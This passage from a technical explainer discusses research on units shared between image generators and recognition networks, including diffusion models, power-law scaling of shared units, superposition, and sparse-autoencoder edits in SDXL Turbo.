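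Showing more pictures, including some that hardly activate the unit, also helps. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people were right 73% of the time when they saw one strongly activating photograph, and 91% of the time when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs. The same change raised accuracy with synthetic images from about 64% to 72%. A GAN search can also produce weakly activating pictures, by minimising the unit's activity.

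Geirhos and colleagues advise using synthetic images to explore what a unit might do, not to confirm it. They also warn that photographs are not a complete safeguard, because other researchers have altered networks so that a unit's top photographs mislead too. For an unaltered network, a larger worry is that the top photographs may share an irrelevant feature, as in the tongue example.

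## Are units still shared when the generator is a diffusion model and the networks are larger?

*Rosetta Neurons* found shared units in three kinds of GAN, but the same search failed on a diffusion model, so it was unclear whether shared units were specific to GANs. In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues reported shared units in diffusion models that can make an image in very few steps. They also found that larger networks share more units, but these units make up a smaller fraction of each network.

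### Why the search failed on latent diffusion

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged images. In one common form of training, a program mixes a photograph with random noise:

noisy image = (1 − t) × photograph + t × noise

The network receives the noisy image and t, a value between 0 and 1, and learns to estimate what to remove. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise at t = 1 and removes a little at a time, often over 20 or more steps. Latent diffusion, the version tried in 2023, runs this process on a compressed image and decompresses the result.

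Every step after the first therefore receives a partly finished picture. After 15 of 20 equal steps, t is 0.25, so the input to step 16 is three quarters picture and one quarter noise. If the picture shows a dog, its ears are probably already visible. A unit that is active on the ears in step 16 might be drawing them or detecting ears that earlier steps drew.

The 2023 team suggested that this was why their search failed. They thought the noisy input probably determines the outcome of each step more than any particular unit does, so the units enhance or edit a picture instead of generating it. This was speculation, and they ran no experiment to test it.

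The suggestion doesn't fully explain the missing matches, because a diffusion unit that only detected ears could still match an ear unit in DINO. The search compares activation maps, not what causes them. The number of steps may have caused a more practical problem, since with 20 steps a unit has 20 activation maps for one finished image, and the early maps come from inputs that are mostly noise.

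### Making an image in one step

A one-step diffusion model turns pure noise into a finished image in a single pass. Its input contains no partly finished picture, so any ears in the image must form inside the network. Each unit also has exactly one activation map per image. The model resembles BigGAN in both respects, with the noise in place of the latent code.

However, the noise is much larger than BigGAN's code, because it contains as many numbers as the image or its compressed version. This doesn't affect matching, but it could make inversion harder.

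Dravid and colleagues used three families of generator:

| Generator | Versions | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| pMF | Three sizes | Makes pixels directly, without a compressed image |
| Sana | 1.6 billion parameters | Makes a compressed image from a text prompt |
| Flux.2 Klein | 4 billion parameters | Makes a compressed image from a text prompt |

They describe all three as one-step models, but Black Forest Labs' page for *FLUX.2 klein 4B* lists that model as distilled to four steps, meaning it was trained to do in four steps what a slower model does in many. A four-step model can produce an image after one step, but the image is usually rougher.

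The recognition models came from three families too. OpenCLIP models learn from images paired with text, DINOv2 models learn from images without labels, and Pixio models learn by predicting pixels. The models have between about 80 million and 5 billion parameters. The researchers matched 13 pairs of one generator and one recognition model, and eight groups of one generator and two recognition models.

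All these networks are transformers. The search followed the 2023 method, but with 50,000 generated images and only one partner per unit.

Because the generators' design and the search settings changed along with the number of steps, the success in 2026 doesn't prove that the many steps caused the earlier failure. Running the new search on a 20-step model and on a one-step version distilled from it would test this more directly.

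### Shared units grow more slowly than the networks

The number of shared units followed a power law:

shared units = c × (total units)ᵖ

Here c is a constant that depends on the models, and the exponent p was about 0.5 to 0.7. The shared fraction would stay the same if p were 1, so with p below 1 it shrinks as networks grow.

Suppose that p is 0.6 and that a network with 40,000 units shares 1,000 of them with its partner:

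| Total units | Shared units | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 400,000 | about 4,000 | 1.0% |
| 4,000,000 | about 16,000 | 0.4% |

With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many units gives about four times as many shared units (10⁰·⁶ ≈ 3.98). An exponent of 0.5 would give 3.2 times as many, and 0.7 would give 5 times as many.

Repeating the analysis with looser matching rules, which allowed each unit several partners, raised the number of pairs, but the exponent stayed in a narrow range below 1. The shared units were also spread over many layers, so the trend doesn't come from one part of the network.

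The vision curve doesn't isolate the effect of generator size, because the generators also differ in design and training data. The three smallest are all pMF models, while the two largest are Sana and Flux.2 Klein. The DINOv2 runs avoid this problem because they use only pMF generators, but they cover just three sizes.

Dravid and colleagues found the same slower-than-proportional growth in four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. As the models grew, their shared units responded more to specialised text such as code and mathematics, while randomly chosen unshared units did not.

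### Untrained networks and shuffled inputs

*Rosetta Neurons* had no baseline for accidental matches, which are more likely in larger networks. The 2026 study therefore included two controls. In the first, the researchers ran the search on untrained networks of different sizes and found few matches, so network design and the number of candidates can't explain the trend without training.

For the second control, they took trained networks and shuffled one network's activation values over all positions of all inputs before computing the correlations. Each unit kept the same values, but they no longer lined up with the other network's. After three shuffles at each size, the search found only about 20 to 100 matches, and these didn't follow the power law.

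Shuffling everything removes position patterns common to all images, as well as the images' content. Suppose one unit in each network is active along the top edge of every picture. Those two units would match in the original search and stop matching after the shuffle, even though neither responds to a visual concept. Comparing each image's map with the map for a different image, without moving any positions, would reveal such pairs, because they would still match.

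The search has to use generated images because a diffusion model's activity exists only while it is generating. When the researchers compared generated images with photographs, the generated images gave about 93% as many matches, but this test covered only recognition models. It therefore doesn't establish whether a diffusion unit and the OpenCLIP unit matched to it respond to the same thing in images the generator didn't make.

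### How networks fit more features than units

The shrinking fraction could mean that larger networks have less in common, or that they share many features that no single unit represents alone. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units.

For example, two units can hold three features:

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
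|---|---|---|
| Nose | 1 | 0 |
| Wheel | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Brickwork | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect a nose from unit 1 alone, which is positive for a nose and negative for the other two features. It can detect a wheel by multiplying unit 1 by −0.5 and unit 2 by 0.87 and adding the results, which gives about 1 for a wheel and −0.5 for a nose or brickwork. This works well when few features are present at once. If all three are present, their values add up to zero in both units and the network can't detect any of them.

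A search that compares single units can miss shared features if the two networks store them in different combinations of units. The problem also affects methods that compare whole layers. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives formulas for how much superposition lowers three standard similarity scores. The scores depend on both which features each network contains and how much their combinations overlap within it. If the nose feature overlaps with the wheel feature in one network and with the brickwork feature in the other, the scores will make the networks look different even if their features are identical.

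Sparse autoencoders can undo some of this mixing. In addition to testing small artificial networks, Longon and colleagues compared trained vision networks with each other and with brains. Replacing units with sparse features usually raised the measured similarity. Apart from any accidental matches, a count of shared units is therefore a lower limit on what two networks have in common.

### Why only some features get their own unit

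To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues treat a network as having a limited budget for separating features. They rank the features by importance and give each one an isolation score:

s = variance from the feature in its clearest unit ÷ (variance from other features in that unit + noise)

If a nose feature contributes a variance of 6 to its clearest unit, other features contribute 1.5 and noise contributes 0.5, then s is 6 ÷ (1.5 + 0.5) = 3. A score above 1 means that the feature accounts for more than half of the unit's variance, so two features that both score above 1 cannot have the same clearest unit.

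The network is assumed to choose the scores that maximise its total benefit:

benefit = Σ wᵣ × log(1 + sᵣ), with the sum of all sᵣ at most κN

N is the number of units, κ is a constant, and wᵣ is the importance of the feature with rank r. The logarithm gives diminishing returns. Raising a score from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10. Importance falls with rank as 1 ÷ rᵝ, where β is greater than 1.

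The best solution gives each feature the score

s = (r₀ ÷ r)ᵝ − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The cutoff grows roughly as N to the power 1/β. With β = 2, four times as many units roughly doubles the cutoff. If it rises from 100 to 200, the scores change as follows:

| Rank of the feature | Score in the smaller network | Score with four times as many units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
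| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 |

The scores also predict which units will match. If two networks isolate a feature with the same score s and mix in other features independently, the expected correlation between their units for that feature is s ÷ (s + 1). A score of 3 gives a correlation of 0.75, and a score of 15 gives 0.94.

Suppose the search reliably finds features with a score of at least 3. The smaller network then has 50 shared units and the larger one has 100. The number of shared units has doubled while the total has quadrupled, giving an exponent of 0.5. The most important features have also become cleaner. The researchers assume that the number of features grows at least as fast as the number of units, so the remaining units must hold a growing number of poorly separated features.

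The theory can fit any exponent below 1, because each one corresponds to some value of β. For example, an exponent of 0.6 requires a β of about 1.67. Measuring feature importance separately and using it to predict the exponent would be a much stricter test of the theory than fitting β afterwards.

Simulated pairs of artificial networks with 1,024 to 131,072 units yielded the predicted exponents. But those networks had the theory's isolation scores built in, so the simulation tests whether the matching search can detect the pattern. It can't show that real training distributes features this way.

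### Shared units become more selective with size

The theory also predicts that as networks grow, shared units become more monosemantic (responding to one coherent feature), while the other units stay mixed or become more so. This prediction doesn't require choosing a value for β.

Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, to check whether each unit's top 20 images had one visual feature in common. They tested five groups of 100 shared units and five groups of 100 unshared units at each network size. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the proportion of shared units that passed rose with network size, while the proportion of unshared units that passed fell.

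The judge was stricter when it was given more images, but the gap between the two kinds of unit was about the same with 2 images as with 50. In a test of its predictions, the judge missed about 30% of the images that activated a unit, and about 13% of the images it selected were wrong. That test used only the smallest OpenCLIP model, so the judge's accuracy on larger networks is unknown. But a general change in accuracy with network size would not easily explain the result, because the two kinds of unit moved in opposite directions.

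The choice of top images could still favour some units. The researchers ranked images by a unit's average activity over all positions. Suppose a network divides each image into 196 patches. An image with an activity of 10 in one patch and none elsewhere averages 0.05, so it ranks below an image with an activity of 0.1 everywhere. The top images for a unit that responds to small details might therefore show something else, and the judge might call the unit mixed. If shared units tend to respond to larger areas, this would exaggerate the difference.

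What counts as one feature also depends partly on wording. The researchers point out that a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one feature if the category is mammals and two if the categories are species. They therefore use the judgements to compare groups of units and don't claim to settle what any one unit means.

### DINOv3 breaks the pattern

When the researchers replaced the recognition model DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, the number of shared units no longer rose steadily with network size.

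DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that keeps some internal statistics close to their values at an earlier stage. Dravid and colleagues suspect this changes how features are distributed across units, but they haven't trained otherwise identical models with and without the constraint to test the idea.

Superposition is one possible explanation for the result. DINOv3 may represent much the same features as DINOv2 but spread them over more units, so the search would find fewer matches even though the networks still shared the features. Comparing sparse features from the two models would help show whether DINOv3 has lost the shared features or only spread them across its units differently.

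Either way, the exception means that size alone doesn't determine how many units two networks share. The training method matters as well.

### The visual world or the training photographs?

*Rosetta Neurons* suggests that networks share units because some visual concepts are "inherently embedded in the natural world". On this view, edges, noses and shadows are so useful for describing photographs that different networks learn them independently.

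The 2026 results support part of this claim, since shared units also appear in diffusion models, which learn very differently from GANs, and in much larger networks. The shrinking fraction is also consistent with the claim, because it occurs in the capacity model even if every network learns from the same list of features.

But shared training data could produce the same results. Of the eight models in the 2023 search, only CLIP had learned from neither ImageNet nor LSUN. The images in these collections reflect what people choose to photograph as well as what exists. For instance, the tench dictionary includes units for people, probably because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch.

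The newer models differ more in their training data: the pMF generators were trained on ImageNet, and OpenCLIP on images and captions from the web. As with the 2023 matches that included CLIP, this makes shared data a less likely explanation for the shared units but doesn't rule it out, because ImageNet's photographs also came from the web and many of the same subjects and camera angles are common in both.

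The capacity model doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because it assumes that the two networks learned from comparable data, which gave them roughly the same list of features. Under that assumption, we should expect shared units whether the features come from the world itself or from photographers' habits.

Similar designs might also contribute. The 2023 search included both convolutional networks and transformers, but every network in the 2026 search was a transformer. The control with untrained networks shows that the design alone doesn't produce many matches, but it doesn't rule out that networks with similar designs, once trained, tend to develop dedicated units for the same features.

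Training networks on photographs of different subjects would separate these explanations. One network could learn only from street scenes and another only from underwater scenes, and a search for matching units could then compare them on a mixture of both. Light and solid objects produce contours and shading almost everywhere, so units for those might still match, but units for car wheels probably would not. If 1,000 units matched between two networks trained on street scenes, but only 300 matched between the street and underwater networks, most of the original matches would depend on subjects that the training photographs shared.

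The evidence so far supports the claim that networks trained on broadly similar photographs often have individual units for the same features, which is more limited than the claim made in 2023. Low-level features such as edges and colours are the concepts most likely to come from the visual world in general. For objects, the influence of the training collections is much harder to rule out.

### Pictures without inversion

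The 2026 study shows its vision units using the generated images that activate them most, with heatmaps of where they are active. It doesn't use inversion to render any of them, so its pictures share the weakness of other top-activating images, which don't separate features that usually occur together.

Unit-guided inversion could in principle work with a one-step diffusion model. A search could adjust the starting noise until a chosen unit followed a target map, as it adjusts z in BigGAN. But because the noise input is larger than z, the search might find unusual patterns that excite the unit without producing a recognisable feature. A penalty on unlikely noise would help, but nobody has shown that it would be enough for these matched units.

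Sana and Flux.2 Klein also take text, so a search could change the prompt instead, as *DEXTER* does with Stable Diffusion. This would keep the pictures closer to what the generator normally makes.

### Sparse features in diffusion models

Directly editing the internals of a diffusion model gives better evidence of what they do than looking at the images that activate them most strongly. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) made such edits to SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that generates an image in one to four steps. They used sparse autoencoders instead of matched units.

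The model has 11 transformer blocks that use the text prompt, and the researchers chose the four with the greatest effect on the picture. At each position of a 16 × 16 grid, they approximated the change made by a block as a sum of learned features:

change ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s₅₁₂₀f₅₁₂₀

Each f is a fixed pattern of activity, and each s is the strength of that pattern at that position. In the best version, at most 160 of the 5,120 strengths could be non-zero at once. The autoencoders learned these patterns from one-step images for 1.5 million prompts, without labels for the features. The researchers edited an image by adding a pattern to the block's output, or subtracting it, at the positions they wanted to change.

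They tested the features by transferring them between two images. For example, they generated a pig and a bunny from the same noise, using prompts that differed only in the animal's name. A segmentation network marked the animal in each image. They then generated the bunny again, subtracting some of its features and adding some of the pig's. The result looked partly like each animal.

The full test had 296 such cases in nine categories, including changes of pose, colour and background. Surkov and colleagues measured how well each edited image fitted the new prompt and how far it had moved from the original. For the same amount of change, edits made with sparse features fitted the prompt better than edits made with single neurons in eight of the nine categories. They also did better than edits made by copying all of a block's activity. The exception was deleting an object, where the object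 sometimes moved to another part of the picture instead.

This suggests that combinations of units are often better controls than single units, as expected under superposition. But some of the difference may come from where the researchers intervened, because the neurons were inside the blocks' multilayer perceptrons, while the sparse features described each block's complete output. Single neurons were less effective but still allowed a fair range of edits.

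Without further training, the autoencoders also described most of the activity in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the ordinary SDXL model over 20 steps. The active features settled early and then changed little. This stability doesn't show whether the features help produce the image or only respond to what earlier steps produced. Adding features to SDXL changed its pictures, however, so at least some of them help produce the image. This is evidence against a strong version of the 2023 conjecture, in which the noisy input leaves a model's internal features with little influence.

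More recent work follows features through the whole denoising process. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) trains separate autoencoders for different blocks and stages to study how concepts develop as the noise disappears. *SharedSAE* (2026) learns one set of features for several blocks and every step. *D-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion transformers, the architecture that Dravid and colleagues used.

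None of these methods requires a matching unit in a recognition model, but a common set of features across steps would make such matches easier to study. A researcher could correlate an ear feature at each step with DINO's ear unit, using DINO's map of the finished image. If the correlation became strong only after the ears were visible in the noisy input, the feature would probably be detecting them. If it was already strong in the first step, when the input was pure noise, the feature would be a good candidate for helping to draw them.
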